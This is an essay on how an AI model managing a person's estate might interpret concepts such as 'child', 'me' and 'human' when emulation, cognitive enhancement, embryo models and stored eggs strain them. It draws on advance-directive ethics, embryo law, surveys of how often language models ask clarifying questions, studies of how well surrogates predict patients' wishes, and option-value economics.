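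Asking only Ana is a little unfair, because she gains if the emulation gets nothing. The assistant should also ask the emulation, separately, what they planned before the scan. The two have opposite interests and the same memories of that time, so their agreement would be good evidence. If the emulation admits it was meant only as a replacement, or Ana admits she promised it half, the assistant can rely on that admission more than on any theory of identity.

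If Ana's body dies after five years, 540,000 dollars will remain. Paying the emulation 6,000 a month would use that up in 90 months. If Ana had wanted a replacement and expected it to live on her money, her children might get nothing, although her instruction mentions them too. A contract with the scanning company shows that she wanted the emulation to exist, but that is weaker evidence than a statement that it should come before her children. Without such a statement, the assistant should treat her legal death as the death she meant and divide the estate. If it refused the emulation an allowance because the emulation wasn't Ana, it can't then make the children wait on the ground that Ana is still running on a computer.

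## Enhancement: which self's wishes count, and who counts as human

Copying could leave two people who each claim to have given an instruction. Enhancement is a technical change that takes someone's body or mind beyond its ordinary range. It leaves only one person, but she may no longer want what she asked for. Suppose Ana is about to have a brain implant that will greatly improve her memory and reasoning. She tells her assistant, "If I try to disinherit my children afterwards, ignore me." A year later, she asks it to change her will to leave everything to an observatory. Her reasons are clear and consistent, and she now finds her old devotion to her family a little narrow.

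Nobody has had to settle a case like this, but philosophers and lawyers have argued for decades about people whose minds change in the opposite direction, through dementia.

### Dworkin's case for the earlier self

In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asks why anyone should respect a choice that is bad for the person making it. He rejects the answer that people usually know their own interests best, because we also let people act against what they themselves think is good for them. Smokers may wish they didn't smoke, and a patient may refuse treatment so that somebody else can have it. If knowing one's own interests were the only reason to respect a choice, a directive written years before dementia would carry little weight, because people are poor judges of circumstances they have never been in.

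Dworkin argues that autonomy lets people shape their lives according to their own values, even if some of them do it badly. Someone with serious dementia has lost the general ability to do this, so their present choices no longer have the authority of autonomous choices. Their earlier choices still do, because how a life ends is part of the life they were shaping.

Dworkin tests this on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If the man is dying, clear-headed and pleading for blood, Dworkin would give it to him, even if everyone were confident that he would be appalled the next day. If instead an accident has deranged him, and he demands blood but would be appalled once he recovered his reason, Dworkin would withhold it. Dworkin treats the cases differently because only the clear-headed man is able to change his mind, not because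 of regret, which the man would feel in both cases.

Dworkin concludes that an earlier decision binds unless the person revoked it while still in charge of their own life. He calls this "precedent autonomy", and admits that it can mean refusing treatment to someone with dementia who pleads to live. Doctors might not bring themselves to refuse, but in his view giving the treatment would violate the patient's autonomy.

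The argument has two limits that matter to an assistant. It applies only if the person actually made a decision about the situation she is now in, so a relative's guess about what would have suited her character isn't enough. It also assumes that the patient is the same person who signed the directive, and Dworkin says that many of his conclusions would fail if dementia ended one person's life and began another's.

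### Dresser's case for the present patient

Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, thinks this gives the earlier self too much power. People often live for years with dementia and adapt to a life they once dreaded. *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (Dresser, 2018) cites psychological research showing that people tend to overestimate how much illness and injury will reduce their well-being. By the time a directive applies, the patient may have forgotten the values behind it and may want other things. Dresser thinks doctors and families should ask how each option would affect the patient now, and reject any that would cause pain or distress. *Dworkin on Dementia* (Dresser, 1995), an earlier reply to Dworkin, argued that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in life.

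Dworkin's defence depends on a distinction between experiential interests, such as pleasure and comfort, and critical interests, which concern whether a life goes well by the person's own standards. Bae explains in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives* that Dworkin generally ranks critical interests higher, and so would follow the directive of Margo, a cheerful woman with Alzheimer's disease. This answers part of Dresser's objection. If a woman refused treatment because she didn't want to end her life dependent on others, she wasn't predicting how happy she would be, so evidence that people predict this badly doesn't undermine her reason. But if she refused because she expected to be miserable, and she isn't, her reason for the directive no longer holds.

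Other critics dispute Dworkin's account of dementia. Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, argues that people with dementia may still be able to value things, and so may still have critical interests and some capacity for autonomy. *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that a directive has only weak authority if the patient is only weakly connected to the person who signed it.

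Dresser seems more persuasive when a directive would end a life that the patient enjoys, because the patient would suffer all the harm of a mistake and nobody could reverse it. Dworkin's view is easier to accept when following the directive does the patient little harm. If a lifelong vegetarian asked her carers never to serve her meat, they should probably go on respecting that after she has forgotten why.

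### Self-binding directives

Psychiatrists and their patients have tried binding a later self in practice. In a self-binding directive, a person agrees in advance to be admitted to hospital and treated under conditions they specify, even if they object at the time. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. These directives suit people with bipolar or psychotic disorders, whose ability to make decisions comes and goes. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that people can't revoke a directive in the circumstances it was written for.

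*Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) compares studies of patients, professionals and others in Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Only the Netherlands had a law specifically on these directives. It requires the writer to be at least 16, and an independent physician to confirm that they can make the decision. The directive must state when compulsory treatment should start, what it should consist of, how long it may last and when it must stop. German law doesn't let people instruct doctors to treat them by force on terms they have set themselves.

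Most of the people studied approved of the idea and thought it could lead to earlier treatment and prevent harm to the patient's health, money and relationships. A directive might even avoid compulsion, because a friend could show it to the patient and persuade them to go to hospital. The complaints were mainly practical, such as unclear instructions, outdated content and staff who couldn't find the document in a crisis. Dutch authorisation can take more than four weeks, a long time for something meant to allow early treatment.

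This evidence is about what people expect from self-binding directives, and there is much less evidence about their results. A Dutch interview study, also called *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, reports that few people have completed one since the law first provided for them in 2008, and that doctors rarely give compulsory care on the basis of one. Scholten and colleagues cite better evidence that psychiatric advance directives, the wider class, significantly reduce involuntary admissions, but most of those don't bind anyone against their later wishes.

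Few of the people studied shared the philosophers' worry that past and present selves might be different people. One reason may be that psychiatric crises usually end, whereas Ana's implant won't wear off. Someone who has recovered from a crisis can say whether the directive was right and rewrite it if it wasn't.

Even in psychiatry, binding a competent person is controversial. According to *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, the main concern is how doctors who step in early can be sure that a patient has lost the capacity to decide. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* opposes contracts meant for a time when these patients are most likely still legally competent. After her implant, Ana resembles those patients more than she resembles someone in a manic episode.

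### When the later self is more capable

Dworkin gives the earlier self authority because the later one has lost an ability. Enhanced Ana has not lost that ability, so his argument favours her. She is like the clear-headed Jehovah's Witness, whose new decision replaces the old one even if his earlier self would have hated it.

However, Dworkin also suggests that a patient may "perhaps" have lost the capacity for autonomy if their choices break radically with their previous values. If this test applied to everyone, it would disqualify religious converts as well as enhanced people. A sharp break in values seems a good reason to check Ana's competence, but poor evidence that she lacks it.

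Dresser's point about forecasting also supports the later Ana. A healthy person can at least talk to people who have dementia, but the first people to have such an implant would have nobody to ask. The argument from weak connection has a drawback for her. If her connection to the earlier Ana is too weak for the old instruction to bind her, that also weakens her claim to the earlier Ana's money.

The assistant could follow one of three simple rules, and each has a case that embarrasses it.

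- **The earlier word governs.** Before the operation, Ana tells the assistant to invest 200,000 dollars in a friend's company for her children, and to ignore any later objection because the implant might make her suspicious. Afterwards she reads the accounts and proves that the company is insolvent. Under this rule the assistant invests anyway, and each child loses 100,000 dollars.
- **The later word governs.** The implant's manufacturer secretly installs an update that makes users devoted to the company. Ana asks to leave it all 900,000 dollars. She is lucid and passes every test of competence, so the assistant has to agree.
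- **The later word governs only if the earlier self accepted how the change came about.** Ana always said she would never have an implant, but surgeons fit one to save her life while she is unconscious. It works well. Five years later she wants to sell her house and move nearer to her daughter, although her old instructions were to keep it. Under this rule the assistant must refuse, and must go on refusing every new wish she has.

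| Case | Earlier word governs | Later word governs | Later word governs if she accepted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insolvent company | Loses 200,000 dollars | Keeps the money | Keeps the money |
| Secret update | Children inherit | Company inherits | Children inherit |
| Emergency implant | Keeps the house | Sells the house | Keeps the house |

The third rule is attractive because it blocks the secret update, but it blocks it for the wrong reason. Bereavement and illness also change people in ways they never accepted, and those people still keep control of their money. The update is wrong because the company produced the wish it stands to profit from.

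A better default is therefore to follow the later Ana while she is competent, unless whoever gains from her new wish caused it. This gives a sensible result in all three cases, though it is less satisfying in the observatory's case. The observatory had nothing to do with the implant, so the default follows her new wish, even though she accepted the operation fearing this effect and told the assistant to ignore her if it happened.

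The Dutch requirement that a directive specify when compulsion ends is useful here. Ana's instruction has no end date, and enforcing it indefinitely would leave a competent woman unable to change her own will. But it should still have some effect. The assistant can show her what she wrote, ask her to respond to it, and wait a fixed period before doing as she asks. The answer would be different if an earlier transfer had put the money legally beyond her control, and anyone who wants to bind their later self should probably make such a transfer.

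### A gift for human patients

Enhancement can also make it unclear who is human. Suppose a woman called Ruth left a hospital two million dollars in 1995 "for the treatment of human patients", and an AI assistant now decides which bills the fund pays. "Human" can mean a member of a biological species, a being whose interests have full moral weight, or one of the people Ruth thought of as her own community. Every patient she had met at the hospital was human in all three senses.

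| Candidate | Member of the species | Full moral status | Member of Ruth's community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily enhanced man | Yes, unless his genome has changed a great deal | Yes | Yes, if he lives there |
| Emulation of a local nurse | No | Possibly, if it is conscious | Depends on whether people treat it as the nurse |
| Stem-cell-based embryo model | Made of human cells, but perhaps not a human organism | Disputed | No |

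Suppose the hospital shared its site with a veterinary college, and Ruth added "human" to keep the money from going to animals. The enhanced man then easily counts as human, and "treatment" becomes the harder word to apply. Repairing a memory implant whose failure has left him confused looks like treatment, while replacing a working implant with a faster one doesn't.

Ruth's purpose doesn't settle whether the fund should help the emulation. Suppose it has panic attacks and asks the fund to pay for therapy. If Ruth's letters are about relieving suffering wherever it occurs, they support paying, provided there is good evidence that the emulation suffers. If they are about helping the town's people, the answer depends on whether its neighbours have accepted it. Without any such evidence, the trustees should ask a court. They could avoid the question for years by spending everything on ordinary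 patients, since a hospital always has more of them, but that would amount to deciding against the emulation.

### Redrawing the boundary of "embryo"

Embryo models are the only candidates in the table that exist today. Researchers grow them from stem cells, without fertilising an egg, to imitate stages of early development. A blastoid resembles a blastocyst, the embryo at five or six days, and includes the cells that would help form a placenta. A gastruloid imitates parts of the next stage, when the body plan appears, but lacks those cells.

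British courts faced an earlier version of the problem. Progress Educational Trust's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning* quotes the 1990 act's definition of an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". Cloning by cell nuclear replacement, which puts the nucleus of a body cell into an egg, involves no fertilisation. Bruno Quintavalle, a campaigner for the Pro-Life Alliance, therefore argued that the act didn't cover cloned embryos. According to the House of Commons Select Committee on Science and Technology, he won in the High Court but lost in the Court of Appeal and the House of Lords.

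In *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, decided in 2003, the Lords held that the words about fertilisation described embryos but were not an exclusive definition. Parliament had used those words to fix when protection began, not which embryos received it. An assistant might reason from purpose in the same way about Ruth's gift. The current British wording, in *Principal terms used*, adds eggs undergoing "any other process capable of resulting in an embryo". That covers cloning but helps little with a blastoid, because it defines an embryo using the word "embryo".

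Australia's definition is broader. *Regulation of research involving human embryos and embryo-like structures in Australia* (2023), a statement from the country's medical research council, NHMRC, explains that the law covers any process that starts the organised development of an entity with a human or altered human genome, if the entity could develop far enough to form the primitive streak, a groove that marks the start of the body plan. In 2020 a laboratory at Monash University told the regulator that it had made blastoids from adult skin cells. The regulator decided that they were human embryos, and the laboratory stopped making them until it received a licence two years later.

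In 2023 the same regulator, NHMRC, decided that one type of gastruloid wasn't an embryo, because it couldn't develop all the parts of one. NHMRC also reinterpreted the rule against growing an embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Embryo models don't always develop on the usual timetable, so NHMRC applies the limit at the stage a normal embryo reaches in 14 days. It reasoned that the number was meant to mark the start of the body plan.

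Japan's guidelines, in force since April 2026, define embryo models as structures that resemble human embryos "but are not human embryos". Kamisato and Akutsu (2026), who helped to develop the rules, explain in *Balancing flexibility and ethical oversight* that experts inferred from mouse experiments that no current model could develop into a baby, even in a womb. The government will reconsider as the models improve. For now, a laboratory in Melbourne needs an embryo licence to make a structure that Japan does not define as an embryo. McKay (2026), in *The Embryo Nobody Conceived, and the Law That Never Saw It Coming*, found no law in the United States that specifies when a model becomes an embryo.

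International guidelines mostly avoid the classification. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) once separated "integrated" embryo models, such as blastoids, from less complete ones. ISSCR (2025) dropped the distinction, called for oversight of all three-dimensional models, and prohibited putting any of them in a womb or growing them to viability. Applying these rules still requires deciding what counts as a model. Lewis and Holm (2026), in *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*, want the guidelines to explicitly require specialist review of structures that form a head-to-tail axis without resembling a whole embryo.

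Martinez Arias, Rivron and colleagues (2026), in *Human stem cell-based embryo models*, separate three reasons for concern, which roughly match the three senses of "human". An embryo model might be able to become a foetus, which bears on whether it is a human organism. It might become sentient, which would give it a claim to moral protection. Or it might grow a hand, a face or a beating heart, and people might see it as one of their own. A regulator can set a different limit for each concern, but Ruth's trustees can't, because her gift uses only the word "human".

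None of these rulings makes an embryo model one of Ruth's patients. Regulators defined "embryo" to decide which experiments need permission, so a blastoid can legally be an embryo in Australia even if no one is trying to treat it. If Ruth's word "treatment" covers research, the fund might still pay for studies that use blastoids to learn why embryos fail to implant, but the patients would be the people hoping to have children.

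## Asking the person, or predicting the answer

Ruth's trustees have to work out what she meant by "human" without her help, but Ana is alive, so her assistant can ask her. It can ask before any technology has changed her situation, and so help her define her words in advance, or it can wait until there is a real case to describe. If it waits too long, someone will have to predict her answer.

### Defining words in advance

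Lawyers who draft wills often define "children", for example to say whether the word covers stepchildren, adopted children or children born after the will. Ana could define it for her assistant as the people she has raised or planned to raise, whoever supplied the egg or gave birth. That would include a baby a surrogate carried for her and exclude a baby born from eggs she had given away.

Philosophers call this preventive conceptual engineering, as opposed to the restorative kind, which repairs a concept after it breaks down. Lundgren (2024), in *Undisruptable or stable concepts*, argues that people can design concepts that avoid disruption, and uses a definition of information security as a case study. The definition refers to "appropriate access" to information rather than any particular safeguard, so it should still apply when the technology changes.

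*Conceptualising conceptual resilience* (Marchiori and Sta. Maria, 2026) uses "conceptual resilience" to mean a concept's ability to keep serving its function under pressure. The paper treats resilience as a matter of degree and points out that a concept nobody has challenged may not have much of it. Before egg freezing, "my children" may have kept working as a concept only because nothing had challenged it.

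Lundgren's abstract definition is resilient because it never needs to change. Marchiori and Sta. Maria add that a concept can last by adapting. Their example is Confucius, who never gave one fixed definition of goodness. He told a talkative student that a good person is hesitant to speak, and told another student to care for others.

Ana could write an abstract definition, such as "everyone I have accepted as my child". It would still work after most changes in reproductive medicine, but if she signed a surrogacy contract and died before the birth, it would be unclear whether she had accepted the child. Or she could write an adaptable instruction that leaves the word "child" open and names someone to decide who counts. That person should probably be a friend rather than one of her two children, who would each lose 150,000 dollars if a third child counted.

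Marchiori and Sta. Maria take no position on whether people should make their concepts more resilient. Doing so seems worth an hour of Ana's time for a standing instruction, but open texture means she can't finish, because she can't decide cases that nobody has thought of.

She should therefore record her reasons as well as her rulings. A reason such as "I want everyone who grew up relying on me to have the same start" would help others decide whether her wishes cover a stepchild or a foster child, and perhaps a kind of child that doesn't exist yet.

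### Writing the question

Once a new case has arisen, the assistant can ask about it directly, but it is easy to write a question that contains its own answer. Suppose it sends Ana this message:

> Your new daughter was born on Tuesday! Shall I include her with your other children?

The message calls the baby her daughter before Ana has said so, and makes a refusal sound like disowning a child. "A stranger has had a baby from one of your old eggs. Shall I keep the estate for your own children?" is just as bad in the other direction. A better version would be:

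> A clinic fertilised an egg you froze nine years ago, and on Tuesday another woman gave birth to a girl from that egg. You asked me to divide your estate among "my children". If you died now and the girl had no share, the two children you raised would receive 450,000 dollars each. If she had an equal share, all three would receive 300,000 dollars each. What would you like me to do, and why? You could also choose a different division, or decide later.

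This question describes the girl without using the disputed word, and gives the result of each reading. The question is about what should happen to the money, because Ana's opinion about what "child" means could differ from what she wants done. Asking why gives the assistant reasons it can use in the next case.

Even this version has to put one option first, and small differences in wording can have large effects. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the options were described by the number of lives saved, 72% chose the one with a guaranteed result, but only 22% of another group chose it when the options were described by the number of deaths. Those people understood every word of the question, and the effect may be stronger when a word's meaning is in doubt, as the meaning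 of "dead" was in Nair-Collins and Gerend's experiments on organ donation.

The assistant can check whether the wording produced Ana's answer by asking again a few weeks later with the options in the opposite order. If she gives the same answer and the same reason, it probably didn't.

### Whether language models ask

All this assumes that the assistant will ask, but the evidence so far suggests that language models rarely do. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten language models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. Most models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether each question was ambiguous, but the models nearly always answered when simply given the questions. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but for at most about 5%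 of the ambiguous questions.

The gap between recognising ambiguity and acting on it may be smaller than this suggests, because many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous. The models were old too, and the best known were GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But it is worrying for an assistant with years of Ana's records that giving the models relevant background passages made them even less likely to ask for clarification. They apparently took the passages as a sign that the question had an answer.

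Newer models ask more often when working on a task, though they vary a lot. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models 100 office tasks each, with incomplete instructions, and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude asked, their first question came on average about halfway through the work. If an assistant dividing an estate asked about the third child only halfway through, it might already have paid one of the others.

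Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3. They took 48 computer tasks and made versions in which the goal, the context or the limits on what the agent could do were ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four "harnesses", the software that gives a model information and tools, for 20,160 runs in total. In three harnesses, the agents asked for clarification in only 8.5% to 10.7% of the incomplete tasks, and in the fourth they asked in 26.6%. The choice of harness had a larger effect on how often agents asked than the choice of model.

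Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated how the agents would have performed with answers by substituting results from fully specified runs of the same task.

| What the task left out | Finished the work | Kept to the limits | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
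| The context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

It is hard to blame an agent for breaking a limit nobody told it about. The more useful result is that the agents rarely asked about missing limits, so answers would have helped little with them. An agent that hasn't been given a goal gets stuck and has a reason to ask, while one that hasn't been told about a limit can finish the job without noticing a problem. Ana's instruction is more like the second case, because the assistant can easily divide 900,000 dollars between two people even if there should have been three.

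Developers can probably improve this. *When and What to Ask* (2026) turns ordinary question-and-answer sets into conversations with missing or misleading information, and trains models against a checklist of what they should have clarified. The trained models asked better questions and gave more accurate answers. However, these tests mostly concern information the user knew but left out. Someone who asks who played Annie, for example, knows which film they mean, but Ana may never have decided about the baby.

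### When asking doesn't work

Carlsmith expects that an AI unsure about a philosophical question can often "just ask us", but he gives three reasons why this may fail. He is writing about manipulation, though the reasons apply to other concepts too.

The case may be too complicated to explain. Carlsmith imagines a superintelligence that has to judge an interaction involving a million bots and an intricate data structure. Ana's case might be a company's offer to run forty copies of her emulation and merge some of their memories every night. Her assistant could describe only the consequences, such as what she would remember and what it would cost. That would often be enough for a decision about money. But the assistant would have to choose which consequences to mention, and that choice could determine her answer.

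There may also be no time to ask. If Ana is losing consciousness and a brain scan has to start within minutes, she can't consider what "me" means. Asking her earlier would solve this, but only if somebody foresaw the case.

The third problem, which arose earlier with manipulation, is that the assistant may choose the answer by choosing the wording. Looking for a neutral wording may not help, because several fair wordings may lead to different answers. The assistant could instead show Ana two of them and tell her that it expects her answer to depend on which she reads. She might then see what was influencing her and reach a view that holds under both wordings, or she might keep changing her answer, which would suggest that she doesn't have a settled view.

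### When the person has no settled view

Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, describe a condition in which this could become common. They define philosophical vertigo as a loosening of the criteria people ordinarily use to make sense of the world, such as those for deciding what counts as a mind or whom to trust. They think people can develop it through long conversations with chatbots, or just by being surrounded by news and arguments about AI.

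On their account, someone with philosophical vertigo is no longer sure what would count for or against her emulation being conscious, which is different from deciding that it is. She may still sound sure, because Pollak and colleagues suggest that the condition can make people express more certainty and that confident opinions may be a symptom of it. If Ana spends a month talking to her emulation and then announces that it is obviously her, her confidence alone is weak evidence that she will think so next month.

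Their argument relies mainly on theory and on clinical reports of people who developed delusions while using chatbots. They think those cases are the extreme end of something widespread, but they don't measure how widespread it is, and most people may never experience it. They also warn that AI systems readily supply interpretations just when a person's assumptions have loosened, so the possibility still matters for an assistant. If Ana's assistant explained four theories of personal identity and then asked her whether the emulation was "me", it might record something it had just taught her as her own view.

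Pollak and colleagues recommend "philosophical corrigibility", which means being clear about what would make one revise a belief. The assistant can ask Ana what would change her view of the emulation. She might say that she would stop thinking of it as herself if it lost interest in her children. The assistant would then know something about her reasons and have a condition to watch for.

If she has no view, she can still form one, but her answer would then be a decision rather than a report of what she had already meant. She is entitled to make that decision about her own money, and the assistant should tell her that she is making it. The assistant should also record it as a decision, because a note that "Ana has always considered the emulation to be herself" could mislead whoever has to interpret her other instructions. Her memory implant raised the question of whether a later decision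 can override an earlier one.

### How well relatives predict

If Ana can't answer, her relatives are the obvious people to consult. Most US states already tell doctors to turn to the family when a patient can't decide and hasn't named someone to decide for them. The relative is supposed to make the choice the patient would have made.

To test how well relatives can predict a patient's wishes, researchers ask the patient what treatment they would want in an imagined situation, and separately ask a relative to predict the answer. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives or other chosen representatives. The predictions were right 68% of the time. Representatives chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's preferences beforehand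 didn't improve accuracy.

Later research has similar findings. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports agreement ranging from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. It gives more reason to think conversation helps, since it includes a 1994 study in which prior discussion was associated with noticeably better predictions, and a 1997 study in which relatives did better after listening to the patient talk about their values. But *I Wish I Knew*, on older couples, concludes that discussion mainly makes people less likely to say they don't know. If that is right, talking to Ana about her wishes could make her children more confident without making their predictions more accurate.

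High agreement can also be misleading. In a separate study of imagined strokes, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, relatives of 200 patients predicted whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug, and 96% were right. But 195 of the patients wanted it, so guessing "yes" every time would have been right for 97.5% of them. The relatives identified only one of the five patients who would have refused. Kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.18, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

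Ana's children might be equally good at predicting that she would want her electricity bill paid, but they could easily miss any unusual view she had about the baby.

### Predicting with a rule or a model

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler then asked whether a computer could do as well as a relative. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), they used surveys of the US public to write a simple rule. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will refuse it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and relatives in 78.4% of the same cases.

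Both figures are about ten points higher than the 68% in the earlier review. The researchers suspected that the scenarios they could use were easier, because many involved the patient's current health or familiar subjects such as comas and resuscitation. They had to leave out any scenario whose outcome the surveys hadn't covered. That was reasonable for a first test, but it means they never tested the rule on a case where the public's opinion was unknown.

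Relatives seem willing to accept this kind of help. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient supported the idea. The other five said they wouldn't use a predictor because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, not the patient's likely choice. Many wanted relatives to keep the final say, and some worried that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care.

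A rule based on what most people want will be wrong about everyone who wants something else. In 2024 the ethicist Brian Earp and colleagues proposed instead predicting a person's wishes with a language model trained on their own writing and past choices. It might identify the rare patient who would want treatment even in a permanent coma. Ana's assistant has years of her messages, so it could build a similar model.

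### Why a good record may not carry over

Suppose the assistant builds two predictors of Ana's choices. One has learned that she provides for people who share her DNA, and the other that she provides for people she has raised. The assistant tests both on 100 choices she has made about her family, such as whose school fees to pay and whom to invite for the holidays. The same people fit both descriptions in all 100 choices, so the predictors give identical answers and each is right 95 times. But they give different answers about the baby from the stored eggs, and their 95% scores give no reason to prefer either one.

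We couldn't tell them apart by observing more of Ana's ordinary choices. A daughter who has predicted her mother's wishes correctly for thirty years may have the same problem.

Studies of relatives show that their predictions can become less accurate even when nobody doubts what the words mean. According to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, relatives in the 2006 review correctly predicted the patient's wishes 79% of the time for the patient's current health but only 58% of the time for dementia. Guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right about 50% of the time. An emulation is much further than dementia from anything Ana's children have seen her decide about.

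Those studies also had each patient's questionnaire answers to check the predictions against. If Ana never had a view about emulations, a prediction of her view can't be correct. At most, we could predict what she would have decided if someone had explained the case and given her time to think, and her decision might depend on who explained it and how.

The assistant can partly make up for this while Ana is well by asking her about twenty imagined cases that have only some of the usual features, such as a stepson she raised or a genetic daughter she never met. It should withhold her answers from the predictor until the predictor has guessed them. The predictors that tied at 95% would then get different scores. Ana might react differently to a real child than to an imagined one, but this would test the predictor on the kind of question it may one day have to answer.

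Ana's relatives can help more by reporting what she said than by guessing what she would have wanted. The assistant can first ask them what she said, when she said it and what she was talking about, and only then ask what she would have wanted. A son who reports that she once called the frozen eggs "my insurance policy" gives others evidence they can weigh, even if he stands to lose 150,000 dollars.

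## Keeping options open instead of settling the question

If Ana hasn't answered and nobody can predict her answer with much confidence, her assistant may still be able to act without choosing a reading. It can look for a reversible act that is acceptable on every reading, and leave the question to Ana or to a later authority such as a court. For example, if Ana dies while the status of the baby from her stored eggs is in doubt, her two older children should get at least 300,000 dollars each on either reading. The assistant can pay each of them 300,000 and hold the remaining 300,000.

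### Option value

Economists worked out what this kind of waiting is worth by studying irreversible choices, such as building on wild land (Arrow and Fisher, 1974, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*; Henry, 1974, *Investment decisions under uncertainty*). Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Planners often replace each uncertain benefit with its average and then choose the option that scores highest. Henry proved that this leads to too many irreversible decisions, even if the planners don't mind risk.

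The trouble with averages is that they ignore what people will learn later. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows this with two periods. A planner can preserve a piece of land or develop it, and development is permanent. At the start of the second period, the planner finds out how much each use is worth. If the land is still wild by then, the option value is

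E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

P and D are the second-period benefits of preserving and developing, and E is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The first term is the expected benefit for a planner who learns P and D before choosing the better use. The second is the expected benefit for a planner who has to choose in advance. The difference is never negative, because the planner who learns more can always ignore the information and make the same choice as the other planner. It is zero if nothing the planner could learn would change the choice.

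OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives an example of a forest that may contain valuable genetic information. Preserving the forest throughout is worth 320 if it does and 60 if it doesn't. Preserving it for now and farming the land later is worth 140 either way. If the two possibilities are equally likely, a planner who has to fix the later use today will choose preservation, which is worth 190 on average. A planner who can wait to find out what the forest contains will get 320 or 140, which averages 230, so the option value is 40. Clearing the forest immediately makes sense only if that is worth more than 230.

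The argument for keeping options open requires that the choice is irreversible, that its value is uncertain, and that we might learn more by waiting. If there is no prospect of learning more, delay gains nothing, as the OECD points out. This matters a great deal for broken concepts, because some of the questions they raise may never have an answer.

### What Ana's scan is worth

Suppose a company has scanned Ana's brain but not started an emulation, and Ana has died. Deleting the scan is irreversible. We can score each outcome by how much it would have mattered to her. Keeping the scan is a loss of 4. There is a 0.5 chance that anyone ever settles whether the scan counts as her, and if someone does, a 0.3 chance that the answer is yes. Running the scan is worth 100 if the answer is yes. If it is no, running it for her sake wastes money she wanted her children to have, a loss of 60.

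Without an answer, running the scan is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 60 = −12, so the assistant would do better to leave it off, which is worth 0. With an answer, the assistant would run it only after a yes, which is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30. The answer is therefore worth 30, and a 0.5 chance of getting it is worth 15. Subtracting 4 for storage makes keeping the scan worth 11.

If the chance of an answer is only 0.1, keeping the scan is worth 3 − 4, or −1, and the assistant should delete it. The break-even chance is about 13%. Ana's opinion about emulations and the value she places on surviving are the same in both versions. Whether to keep options open therefore depends on how likely it is that someone will settle the question.

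The result also depends on how bad a mistake would be. If the harm from wrongly running the scan were only 20, running it without an answer would be worth 30 − 14 = 16, and there would be much less reason to wait.

If a brain has been preserved but not yet scanned, the preservation must also have worked. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026) surveyed 334 US doctors, whose median estimate was a 25.5% chance that preservation under ideal conditions could keep enough information for revival. Multiplying the 15 units by 0.255 gives about 3.8, slightly less than the cost of storage.

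These inputs are guesses, and small changes in them can reverse the decision. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. Likewise, finding out whether Ana values survival as an emulation at 100 or 10 may be more useful than refining the estimated chance of an answer.

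### Money and embryos

People who hold disputed money often wait like this until a court decides, as JPMorgan Chase did with Isabel Marsh's trust. The two adopted children, who turned out to be entitled to everything, waited about five years even though nobody opposed them.

Frozen eggs, sperm and embryos are options in a more literal sense, because people store them to postpone a decision about having children. Britain lets patients store them for up to 55 years if they renew their consent every ten years. Morgan (2026), in *AA and Others*, sets out the procedure. The clinic must write to the patient more than a year before each ten-year period ends, and again when it ends if the patient hasn't renewed. The patient then has six more months to renew. If they don't, and the clinic has sent both notices, the law treats consent as withdrawn and the clinic must dispose of the material. Embryos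 can stay in storage for another six months, but the regulator's guidance doesn't let patients use them or renew consent during that time.

This scheme went wrong even though it has a deadline, a decision-maker and a default. Some clinics failed to tell patients that they had to renew, and the legislation had no rule for that case. On 23 December 2024, with clinics due to destroy embryos by the end of the month, patients made an emergency application to the High Court. The duty judge declared continued storage lawful for the time being, and nobody could destroy or use the disputed material in the meantime.

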